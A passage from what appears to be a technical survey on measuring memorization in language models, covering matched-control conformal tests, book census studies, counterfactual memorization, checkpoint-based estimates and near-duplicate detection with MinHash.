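The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that if the candidate were a non-member, swapping its score with any control's would make no statistical difference. This fails if the candidates are easier to predict than the controls for reasons unrelated to memorization. If the candidates are software licences and the controls are blog posts, many licences will exceed the threshold simply because they are formulaic, and the false-positive rate will be higher than stated. The opposite error occurs when some controls were in the training data. They may score high because the model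 memorized them, which raises the threshold and makes the test miss real memorization.

Even with perfect matching, the guarantee has limits. N controls can't guarantee a false-positive rate below 1/(N + 1), which is 0.1% for 999 controls. The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible sets of controls, and some sets give a threshold that is somewhat too low. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true false-positive rate is above the target for about 44% of possible sets, though it is at most 0.18% for 95% of them. The rate also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at 1% should expect about 50 false positives.

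A conformal test needs no special rule for prompts that tell the model to repeat a passage. With these prompts, the controls score as high as the candidates, which raises the threshold, so the test does not flag the candidates as memorized.

A candidate that fails the test may still be memorized, as with any failed extraction. The test limits how often researchers wrongly claim memorization, but it does not measure how much memorization they miss.

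### Ten-token and fifty-token matches on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 candidate passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data end, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with 50-token prefixes and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

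| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor from the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token suffixes, the floor is about 24% of the rate for training passages, so this procedure would report roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction on Wikipedia text even without any memorization. The comparison doesn't show which reproduced passages make up that quarter. For 50-token suffixes, the floor comes from a single reproduced control, which contained text from before the cut-off. These results support the convention of requiring at least 50 tokens. Single-token matches are almost useless as evidence of memorization, because the model correctly predicted the next token for 65% of training passages and 58% of controls.

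To correct for false positives, Cooper and colleagues define the calibrated memorization rate:

calibrated rate = share of members above the threshold − share of non-members above it

They estimate the second term by the false-positive rate that the controls support. Calibrated rates can be compared fairly only at the same false-positive rate, and researchers can't choose that rate with greedy decoding, because each passage either matches or doesn't. With generation probabilities, they can move the threshold until the false-positive rates are equal. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the calibrated rate was 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token suffixes. The longer suffixes gave more evidence of memorization even though the model reproduced them less often.

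The thresholds explain this result. Many 10-token continuations are easy to guess, so some controls had probabilities close to 1, and a candidate needed a probability above 0.95 to be distinguished from them. Unseen 50-token suffixes were rarely that predictable, and the threshold fell to 0.0000089, about a hundred times lower than the 0.1% cut-off in the studies of whole books. This suggests that the fixed cut-off is cautious for 50-token passages. For 10-token passages, the same cut-off would classify many merely predictable continuations as memorized.

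Controls from after the cut-off date may still contain text the model has seen, because new articles can reuse old text. Cooper and colleagues found reused text in 12 of the 5,000 controls, and ten of those 12 were among the highest-scoring. At the strictest possible false-positive rate, 0.02%, a single high-scoring control sets the threshold, and removing the 12 raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Similar overlap with the training data may explain some reports of models completing text that researchers had removed from it.

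Controls also help when comparing models. A larger model usually predicts all text better, so a higher reproduction rate doesn't prove that it memorized more. With a separate threshold for each model and sampling from the full vocabulary, the calibrated rates for OLMo 2 at a 1% target were 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.08% for the 13-billion model and 11.38% for the 32-billion model. On this measure, memorization increased with size at the 1% target, but at a 0.1% target the two larger models both had rates of about 3.7%.

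### A census of single books

The conformal test can estimate how much Wikipedia text a model has memorized, but an author wants to know about one book, where there is no population to sample from. Cooper and colleagues instead use what they call a census. They score every overlapping 50-token suffix in the book, as in the earlier studies of Books3, and take the threshold from a matched book.

They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from Books3. The control for each was a book by the same author, published after the model's training cut-off in December 2023. The threshold was the highest generation probability of any suffix in the control, rounded up to the next power of ten. Since one memorized quotation in the control could inflate this threshold, they first removed passages that the author had taken from older sources. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan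 Poe's poem "The Raven". They had Claude search the web for the origin of high-scoring passages, and a person checked every passage before removing it.

| Book in the training data | Matched control | Threshold | Share of the book memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
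| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none |

*Killer Instinct* is a useful check on the method because being in the training data was not enough to give it a high score. Its scores were almost indistinguishable from those of its control, and only one suffix passed the threshold.

The percentages for the other three books are less certain than they look, because each threshold comes from the single highest-scoring passage in one control book. A different control could have moved the threshold, and without a false-positive rate for the census, we can't tell how much this matters. Cooper and colleagues therefore also counted only passages with probabilities at least 100,000 times the threshold. Coverage fell to 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*, so most of the result does not depend on passages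 near the threshold. The coverage figures can also include famous quotations that the model learned elsewhere, because the researchers removed older quotations from the controls but not from the training books.

Closely matched unseen text is not always available. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a researcher testing a Sherlock Holmes story would have to use recent mysteries by other writers, or English prose in general, as controls. The researcher could then claim only that the model predicts the Holmes story better than it predicts the controls, which might partly reflect its familiarity with Conan Doyle's style.

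The thresholds in the table are at least 18 orders of magnitude below the 0.1% cut-off. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study of books did not count very low probabilities as extraction, and compared such outputs to those of a monkey at a typewriter, which will eventually type any text by chance. The matched comparison shows why this analogy is misleading. Picking 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would produce a given passage with a probability of about 10⁻²²⁵, while Llama's knowledge of English and of an author's style raised the most predictable unseen passages to between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Neither chance nor general predictability explains a probability well above that level.

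### Memorized but not extractable

Passages with probabilities near these thresholds would almost never appear in sampled output. Cooper and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to call them extractable, and propose a new definition of extractable memorization. The researcher first fixes an extraction procedure, a budget of n attempts and a tolerance δ for failure. A passage is extractably memorized if it meets two conditions:

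1. Its score is above the threshold from the matched comparison.
2. The procedure produces it within n attempts with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

They illustrate the definition with a budget of 100,000 attempts and a 95% chance of success, which requires a generation probability of about 0.00003. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book is extractable verbatim by this standard. More than half of the book is therefore memorized but not extractable verbatim within that budget. If up to five token edits are allowed, the extractable share rises to 18.7%.

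The right budget is a matter of judgement and differs between a curious user and a company with a data centre. Beam search can also extract text. Using about as much compute as 20 samples, it recovered 10.4% of the book verbatim, including 1.8% that would have taken more than 100,000 samples. The definition therefore allows any decoding method that uses comparable compute. As in the earlier book studies, the figures assume a user who already has the book.

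### Comparing the suffix with itself after other prompts

Matched controls are hard to find for many kinds of text. Tiwari and colleagues avoid the need for unseen text by checking whether the model would produce the same suffix after unrelated prefixes. They call a sequence prior-aware memorized if it meets two conditions, where p is the prefix, s is the suffix, and m and n are thresholds:

P(s | p) > m

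P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition is the usual one for extraction. The second removes suffixes, such as "John Doe", that are likely after all sorts of text. The estimate of P(s) is the suffix's average probability after 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data. Computing this takes much less compute than training new models.

To choose n, they averaged the ratio over stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". Unlike a conformal threshold, this average does not correspond to a known false-positive rate. About a dozen phrases written to be predictable are also a poor match for the web text being tested.

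Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization, the difference that training on an item makes. They took 50 prefix-suffix pairs from a collection of Wikipedia articles, with names as suffixes. The names ranged from "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times in the collection, to "Starlicide", which occurs once. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on the whole collection, then trained another model for each pair with that pair left out. The logarithm of the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, so it accounts for about half of the variation. This makes the ratio a reasonable proxy for ranking sequences, which is how Tiwari and colleagues describe it, but a poor substitute for retraining when measuring a single sequence.

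They then applied both conditions to Llama and OPT models with up to 13 billion parameters and estimated that 55 to 90% of the sequences that seem memorized are just common. The 90% figure is for names four tokens long, many of them countries, politicians and celebrities. That figure is plausible because a four-token name can be easy to guess, and it fits the OLMo result that short matches produce many false positives.

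The result for 50-token suffixes is harder to accept. Tiwari and colleagues set m at 0.0001 for these, about 11 times the threshold that only 0.1% of unseen Wikipedia passages were expected to beat in OLMo 2 32B. A matched comparison would probably count many of the same sequences as memorized. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they use different models and texts, and web pages contain more boilerplate than Wikipedia does. But a low ratio can also arise when a model has memorized a passage so thoroughly that it tends to produce the passage after many prefixes. "Common" then describes the model's behavior and doesn't rule out that the model learned the wording from copies of one text. The counts are also small, with between 4 and 29 long sequences meeting both conditions across the OPT models and all the values of n tested.

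The ratio is also high for answers that a model works out from the prompt, as in the example of 2 to the power 100. If the model gave the correct digits a probability of 0.9 after the question, and P(s) were as high as one in a billion, the ratio would be 900 million, whereas the highest score among the published examples of names is 4,052. Copying from the prefix can also raise the ratio. The example that scored 4,052 has the suffix "South Atlantic Sea Zone", and its prefix already contains "Sea Zone". The ratio therefore filters out text that is likely after any prefix, but it doesn't distinguish a memorized link between prefix and suffix from one that the model infers.

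Adversarial compression also fails on calculated answers, because a short question can have a long answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that a chat model answers "count from 1 to 1000" with a long, entirely predictable text, which gives a very high compression ratio. They treat such prompts as a grey area outside the scope of a test meant for creative works.

A matched comparison can test whether a model has memorized the digits of 2 to the power 100, but only if the controls are other calculations of similar difficulty whose answers do not appear in the training data. Random 31-digit numbers match the answer in length and format, but a model that calculates correctly will still give the answer a higher probability than any of them. If the model gives the control answers equally high probability, the threshold rises and the test does not indicate memorization. If it gets nearly all the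 control calculations wrong but still produces the digits of 2 to the power 100, it has probably memorized those digits.

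## Comparing models trained with and without an item

A matched control shows how well a model predicts text that resembles an item, but not how well it would have predicted the item itself without training on it. To measure that, researchers compare models trained with the item to models trained without it. The difference in their performance on the item is the item's counterfactual memorization.

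Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the measure for classifiers. For a training example i,

mem(i) = P(correct label for i, training with i) − P(correct label for i, training without i)

The probabilities are over the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. Feldman points out that the average of these scores, over all examples and all possible training sets, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. The individual scores therefore show how that gap is spread across examples.

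Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the idea to language models:

mem(x) = mean performance on x of models trained with x − mean performance on x of models trained without x

They measured performance by per-token accuracy, the share of positions in a document where the model's most likely next token is correct. At each position, the model receives the true text so far.

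Suppose that models trained with a certain news report predict 62% of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it predict 30%. The report's score is the difference, 0.32. A web page built from a common template might have accuracies of 71% and 69%, for a score of 0.02. Nearly all of the models' accuracy on the page comes from training on other pages with the same template, so comparing only the 71% and the 62% would make the page wrongly appear to be the better memorized of the two.

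### One pool of models for every item

Comparing two models that differ only in whether their training data include the item is too noisy to be useful, because even two training runs on identical data produce models with different accuracies on a given document. If the accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.07, more than three times the templated page's 0.02. *TRAP* points out that a single pair of models trained on opposite halves of a dataset gives an estimate that is correct on average. That estimate still varies with both the random split and the randomness in training.

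Repeating the experiment for every item would cost far too much. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that it would take millions of training runs to score 50,000 examples with a standard deviation below 0.1. They proposed a procedure that uses the same models for all the examples:

1. Draw t random subsets of the dataset, all the same size.
2. Train one model on each subset.
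3. For each item, divide the models into those whose subset included it and those whose subset did not.
4. Subtract the second group's mean performance on the item from the first group's.

Each model belongs to the first group for some items and to the second group for all the others. The number of models needed therefore depends on the precision required and not on the number of items. If p is the share of the data in each subset, or the share left out if that is smaller, the mean squared error of a score is at most

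1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t)

plus a term that is negligible when t is large. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 image classifiers on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, so p was 0.3 and the typical error was at most about 0.05.

These scores come from models trained on subsets of the data, so they can differ from the scores obtained by removing one item from the full dataset. Larger subsets reduce this difference but leave fewer models trained without each item. Suppose a document has one near-duplicate and each subset contains a quarter of the data. About three quarters of the models trained without the document will also lack the near-duplicate, so the document will score higher than it would if it were the only item removed from the full dataset.

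### Which documents score high

Zhang and colleagues took about two million documents from each of three collections: RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and the English part of Wiki40B (Wikipedia). For each collection they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters. They trained each model for 60 passes over its own random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not.

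Unconventional text scored highest. In RealNews, an announcement printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, and a recipe and a page that mixed English with Arabic both scored about 0.58. Reports of particular events, such as an article about a Texas student's suspension (0.28), usually came next. Templated text scored lowest. Two pages about newly issued stock options, which differed in little more than company names and figures, each scored about 0.04. Whole websites followed the same pattern. Scores were high for the United Nations Digital Library, which has many multilingual documents, and very low for a site that generates a similar page for every US zip code.

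The hardest texts also scored low. Many were badly formatted or in foreign languages, and the models could not predict them well even after 60 passes. A garbled page with accuracies of 10% and 8% gets the same 0.02 as the templated page in the example above, for the opposite reason, so interpreting a low score requires both accuracies. Scores peaked for texts of intermediate difficulty, partly because the score is a difference between two accuracies and can't exceed either the accuracy of the models that saw the text or the error rate of the models that did not.

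On RealNews, the models averaged 47.6% accuracy on their training documents and 31.1% on validation documents, which implies an average score of about 0.165. At some point in training, 99.5% of the documents scored above 0.1, but only 15% scored above 0.2. Most of the gap therefore came from moderate memorization of almost every document. In GPT-2, the gap was small and the clearest memorization was in a few documents.

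To check whether 400 models were enough, Zhang and colleagues divided them into separate groups and compared the document rankings from each group. The rankings were unstable with a few models per group but agreed closely once each group had 96. A ranking from 192 of the models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with the ranking from all 400, although the overlap between the two sets inflates this figure.

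### Influence on other texts

The same models can show how a training document x affects performance on a different text x′. Its counterfactual influence is

infl(x ⇒ x′) = mean performance on x′ of models trained with x − mean performance on x′ of models trained without x

Counterfactual memorization is the special case of influence in which x′ is x itself. Computing influence requires no further training, only running the existing models on x′.

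Most validation documents received almost no influence from any single training document, as one would expect when models rely on patterns that many documents share. The exceptions in RealNews were mostly copies or close relatives:

| Training document and validation document | Memorization score of the training document | Influence on the validation document |
|---|---|---|
| The same report on Israeli archaeologists, at "http" and "https" versions of one address | 0.378 | 0.378 |
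| A nearly identical report on former Pope Benedict XVI, on two websites | 0.165 | 0.121 |
| Two slightly different accounts of one ice hockey game | 0.144 | 0.067 |
| Two reports of one turkey recall, one much more detailed | 0.209 | 0.036 |

In the first row, training on one copy helped the model just as much with the other copy. A researcher who used the second copy as unseen text would have counted memorization as generalization. Researchers can also measure how much leaked test questions raise a benchmark score by comparing models trained with and without them.

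A high memorization score did not guarantee a large influence. Documents that scored above 0.4 had less influence than those that scored somewhat lower, probably because many were low-quality text with nothing that would help predict another document. The validation sets were also much smaller than the training sets, so they often contained nothing related to a memorized document.

Zhang and colleagues also measured influence on 24,576 articles generated by Grover, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on all of RealNews. The largest influences were about half as large as those on the validation set. This is indirect evidence about Grover, because the scores measure how training documents affected the 112-million-parameter models' predictions of Grover's text, and those models were trained on only part of Grover's training data.

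### Memorizing rare cases can improve accuracy

Memorization is harder to separate from generalization when a training item affects how a model handles examples it hasn't seen. For instance, a model may label an unusual photograph correctly only because it memorized a similar one. Feldman argues that on many kinds of data, a learner can't approach the best possible accuracy without this kind of memorization.

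Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. Their frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few subpopulations are common and many rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data. Feldman also assumes that a learner can't reliably label examples from a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one of them.

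A training set of n examples will contain many subpopulations represented by exactly one example. Some of these have a frequency of around 1/n, so more examples from them are likely to appear in future data, and memorizing the label will help predict theirs. Others are outliers so rare that memorizing them has almost no benefit. A learner that has seen one example of each can't tell the two kinds apart, so it has to memorize the outliers too to get the benefit of memorizing the others. The same reasoning applies to some mislabeled examples, as long as the given label is still the learner's best guess.

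Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to memorize:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works out a case with n = 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guessed would get 90% of these wrong. Guessing would therefore add about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points, to an unavoidable error of 15%.

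Feldman and Zhang tested the theory on images. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but the theory also predicts that particular memorized images help with particular test images. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 888 test images that depended strongly on at least one memorized training image of the same class, and 774 of these depended on only one. Removing those training images lowered accuracy on the 888 from 72.1% to 45.4%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%.

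Some of this benefit is an artifact of how people collected the photographs. The pairs with influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or pictures taken in the same session. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of those showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs, as the theory predicts.

In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), removing the ImageNet images with the lowest self-influence hurt accuracy more than removing those with the highest. Self-influence is a mathematical approximation of an example's effect on its own prediction that requires no retraining. The result is compatible with Feldman's claim that a learner needs the rare examples to get close to the best possible accuracy, though it seems to conflict with it, because Feldman does not claim that rare examples matter more than typical ones. How much the rare examples matter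 depends on the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that theoretical results of this kind may not carry over to more typical datasets.

### Memorization over the course of one training run

A pool of models shows what a training procedure tends to memorize, which may differ from what one particular model has memorized. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism, and experiments by Hayes and colleagues suggest that the difference can be large. In their 140-million-parameter models, many texts had close to an even chance of being recognized as training data, and changing the order of the data could change whether a text was recognized.

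Lesci and colleagues avoid retraining by using checkpoints from a single run. They borrow a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Here the treated group is the text that the model trained on between two checkpoints, and the untreated group is held-out text:

memorization = (after − before, on the trained text) − (after − before, on the held-out text)

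Suppose we measure performance by log-probability, and a model's average goes from −3.10 to −3.00 nats per token on the trained text and from −3.12 to −3.05 on the held-out text. The model improved by 0.10 on the trained text, but it also improved by 0.07 on the held-out text by getting better in general, so the estimate of memorization is 0.03. This assumes that the model would have improved equally on both kinds of text if it had trained on neither, which is a weaker assumption than equal difficulty at the start.

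Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 100 training sequences from each interval of 1,000 training steps. This produced a memorization profile for each model, a grid showing how strongly it had memorized the text from each interval at every later checkpoint. Larger models memorized more and retained it longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorization. Training on a text had the strongest immediate effect early in the run, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was high, but these large adjustments also overwrote what the model had stored earlier. By the end of the first pass through the data, many intervals had no detectable effect left, and the effect was strongest for the most recent ones. The profiles were similar enough across sizes that a 410-million-parameter model's profile could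 predict much of the 12-billion-parameter model's.

This method takes much less compute than training hundreds of models, and it measures memorization in the developer's actual model. However, it averages over text from the same interval instead of scoring single items, so a few strongly memorized passages could go unnoticed among many forgotten ones. It also requires saved checkpoints and a record of the training order, which few developers publish.

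### Comparing with the best a model could have done

Counterfactual memorization can also be too high because the models trained without the item get worse at predicting it as training continues. In the experiments on RealNews, C4 and Wikipedia, validation accuracy began to fall after about five of the 60 passes through the training data. By the end, models that had not seen a document predicted it less well than they would have much earlier in training. Part of each final score therefore reflects that decline rather than anything stored by the models that had seen the document.

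The contextual memorization of Ghosh and colleagues corrects for this by using a stricter baseline. They take the lowest loss that the item reaches at any epoch when it is left out of training, and count the item as memorized only when its loss with training falls below that minimum:

contextual score = (lowest loss without the item − current loss with the item) / lowest loss without the item

Suppose a string's loss in a model trained without it falls to 1.5 at epoch 5 and rises to 2.0 by epoch 50, while a model trained with it reaches 1.2 at epoch 50. On the same relative scale, the counterfactual score at epoch 50 is (2.0 − 1.2)/2.0, or 0.40, and the contextual score is (1.5 − 1.2)/1.5, or 0.20. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual score and that contextual memorization never begins before counterfactual memorization. This is because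 the lowest loss over all epochs in the model trained without the string can't be higher than that model's loss at the current epoch.

Computing contextual memorization directly takes no less computation, because it requires a separate training run without each string. As a shortcut, Ghosh and colleagues use the loss on an unseen string that is about equally frequent in the language. This worked well for their artificial languages, whose grammars they had written. It is riskier for ordinary text, because two equally common sentences can differ greatly in how hard they are to predict.

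Ghosh and colleagues used the measure to test whether a language model can learn a language as well as possible without memorizing any training strings. At the epoch with the lowest test loss, their models had memorized nearly all the strings from a language with little repetition and a sizable share of the strings from a more repetitive one. They conclude that some memorization is unavoidable. This result supports that conclusion less strongly than Feldman's theorem does, because it shows that memorization had occurred by the time the models performed best, not that it was necessary for that performance. The researchers also tried dropping strings from training while the loss on those strings was low. This reduced contextual memorization and left the test loss about the same or lower, so at least some of the original memorization was unnecessary.

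### Larger models and a single pass

Training 400 copies of a leading language model to score its training data is impractical. There are shortcuts, such as the ratio that Tiwari and colleagues compute from a single model, but not all of them work. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all of CIFAR-100 and then retrained only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. This method found 38 images with memorization scores above 0.25, whereas full retraining found 18,099. Most of the memorization was in the earlier layers, which had already been trained on every image.

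Small models trained for 60 epochs are also a poor guide to how much a typical language model memorizes. Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 models, most for one pass, to test membership inference. They measured success as the chance that a random training text gets a higher score than a random unseen text, so guessing gives 0.5. Success for a 44-million-parameter model was 0.620 after one pass over a dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, although the model processed the same amount of text each time. For a 140-million-parameter model, success rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes.

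*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model with a realistic training history, trained with and without a set of documents. The model's developers had trained it on four trillion tokens and then on a final stage of 50 billion. Banaei and colleagues repeated the final stage with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of the text segments with documents of their own. They had arranged these documents in 7,814 pairs of similar length, source and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The developers' original model served as the version trained without the documents.

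Among 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, inserting one document of each pair once raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token relative to its partner, making each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of the pairs, so the average effect is clear. The evidence for single documents was much weaker. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the partners, Banaei and colleagues could identify only 3.8% of the inserted documents.

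The inserted documents also changed the model's predictions of text it had never seen, which was a bigger problem than randomness between runs. Two of the developers' own runs with different data orders gave very similar results on unseen documents. But scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had held back gained 0.0421 nats per token because the model had trained on other papers, and inserted papers gained only 0.0232 more. Without the held-back partners for comparison, the estimate of how much the model had memorized about an inserted paper would have been nearly three times too large. Training models on many random subsets avoids this error by averaging over different selections of the other documents.

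Documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage had a large immediate effect, but at most 21% of it remained at the end. Documents inserted in the last sixth had an immediate effect about a quarter as large, and 82% of it remained. These differences nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents looked about equally memorized in the final model. Only the intermediate checkpoints showed how much the model had forgotten.

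### What counts as one item

The result of a with-and-without comparison depends on what the researcher leaves out of training and which tokens they score. Zhang and colleagues treated each document as one item and averaged over all its tokens, which can hide memorization of a short passage. If a 500-token document contains a seven-token phone number, perfect memorization of the number adds at most 0.014 to the document's score.

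If a passage appears on a thousand web pages, removing one page makes almost no difference, so documents with many near-duplicates tend to have low counterfactual scores. Removing every copy could make a very large difference. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times into one model's training data and left them out of the other's. The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 nats per token for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. At that rate, removing one of the 32 copies would lower the log-probability by only about 0.02 nats per token. Someone who wants to know whether a model holds their phone number because it was in the training data should therefore treat all the pages that contain the number as one item.

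## Near-duplicates in the training data

Researchers have to find all the copies of a text before they can treat them as one item. Searching only for identical documents misses many copies, because one news report can appear on several websites with different headers, and thousands of web pages can share a template and differ only in names and dates. Lee and colleagues searched for long passages that match exactly and for documents that match approximately, and both methods later became common practice.

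### Finding the copies

To find exact matches, the researchers joined a whole dataset into one long sequence and listed every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Entries that start with the same passage are next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" are, so a program can find every repeated passage by comparing neighbours in the list. If two documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens, the researchers cut it from one of them. Matches of fewer than ten tokens were common in ordinary text, but when the researchers checked 25-token matches by hand, they found no accidental ones. They doubled that length to be safe.

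This search can find a paragraph that two otherwise different documents share. It can't find two pages that have the same wording except for a different name every 30 tokens. For such pages, Lee and colleagues compared the sets of five-word sequences in each document, using a measure known as the Jaccard index:

overlap = number of sequences in both documents / number of sequences in either document

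The sentences "The museum opens at nine on weekdays and closes at five" and "The museum opens at ten on weekdays and closes at five" each have 11 words and therefore seven five-word sequences. Five of the seven include the changed word, so the sentences share only two. Together they have 12 different sequences, so the overlap is 2/12, or 0.17. In a 500-word page, the same one-word change would leave an overlap of 0.98, and about 11 scattered changes would bring it down to 0.8.

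Computing this overlap for every pair of documents in a large dataset would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it from short summaries. It uses a hash function to give each five-word sequence an arbitrary but fixed number, then keeps the smallest number in each document. In the museum example, each of the 12 sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two sentences get the same minimum only if that sequence is one of the two they share, so the chance of a match equals the overlap, 2/12.

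Lee and colleagues repeated this with 9,000 hash functions, divided the results into 450 groups of 20, and treated two documents as a possible match if all 20 minimums agreed in at least one group. For documents with overlap s, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This is 99.5% for an overlap of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and 0.04% for 0.5, so the program rarely wastes time on dissimilar pairs. For each possible match, they calculated the true overlap and, if it was above 0.8, the edit similarity:

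edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer document

The method counts documents as near-duplicates if they pass the overlap test and also have an edit similarity above 0.8. The museum sentences have an edit similarity of 0.91 but would fail the overlap test, so the method can miss short texts that a reader would call copies.

The two searches found different amounts of repetition in four datasets:

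| Dataset | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in a repeated 50-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |
| One Billion Word (single sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% |

C4 and RealNews had already been filtered for duplicates with simpler methods, but one 61-word sentence about wedding design still occurred 61,036 times in C4.

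### A tenfold drop in copied output

In 2021, Lee and colleagues measured how duplicated training text affects a model's output. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions, then generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt. When the model had trained for one pass on the original data, 1.926% of the tokens it generated belonged to 50-token passages copied from the training set. The figure was 0.189% when the data had been deduplicated with MinHash and 0.138% when exact repeated passages had been removed. Deduplication generally did not make the models worse at predicting held-out text.

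The tenfold drop partly reflects which texts came up, so it does not show that the models memorized each text a tenth as well. Without a prompt, a model tends to produce text in rough proportion to how often it occurs in the training data, so a sentence with 61,036 copies is much more likely to appear than a sentence with one. Prompting avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the text. When Lee and colleagues used the openings of duplicated training documents as prompts, the model trained on the original data closely matched the real continuation more than 40% of the time. Even the models trained on deduplicated data copied more often from these documents than from unique ones, perhaps because the searches missed some copies or because the duplicated documents were easier to predict.

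Some validation and test data also has near-duplicates in the training data. This was true of about 4.6% of C4's validation documents and 14.4% of RealNews's. An earlier model, Transformer-XL, had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 10.11 on One Billion Word test sentences with a near-duplicate in the training set and 23.58 on unique ones. Experiments on C4 suggest that at least part of this advantage comes from exposure to the copies, and not only from duplicated text being easier to predict. Removing duplicates from the training data made models clearly worse at predicting the validation documents that had copies there, while smaller models did about equally well on unique documents with or without deduplication.

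### More copies, higher extraction, lower counterfactual scores

The more often a text is repeated, the easier it usually is to extract. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, calls the effect of duplication on memorization large and immediate, but notes that models also memorize text with little or no duplication. Counterfactual memorization, by contrast, tends to be lower for texts with more near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues searched their 2.01 million RealNews documents with MinHash and found about 38,000 with at least one near-duplicate, defined as a document with edit similarity above 0.7. Among these, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and the counterfactual score was −0.39.

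The reason is that a model trained without a document has often seen its copies. Each model trained on a random quarter of the data, so it had a 75% chance of missing any given copy. If a document has ten other copies, the probability that a model trained without the document also lacks all ten is

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

Of the roughly 300 models that did not train on the document itself, only about 17 would have trained on no copy of its text. On average, models that did not train on the document trained on 2.5 of the other copies, and models that did trained on 3.5 copies, including the document. The score therefore mostly compares models trained on a few copies with models trained on one more.

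One more copy makes little difference only if the model has already learned most of what it can from the text. That is likely here, because the models trained on their data 60 times and per-token accuracy can't rise above 100%. In the single-pass experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the effect on log-probability was almost proportional to the number of copies, up to 32. Under those conditions, one copy among many would not score much lower than a copy on its own. The correlation of −0.39 is also modest, and some of it may come from templated pages, which score low even when the related pages are too different to count as near-duplicates.

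### Ten altered copies

Removing exact duplicates would solve the problem of repeated text if models learned each altered version separately. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether they do. They used Llama 2 7B to generate 100 artificial sequences, each 100 tokens long, and inserted ten versions of each sequence into a different public-domain book. They left one version unchanged and replaced a fixed number of tokens in each of the other nine, at different positions each time. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on the books for one pass.

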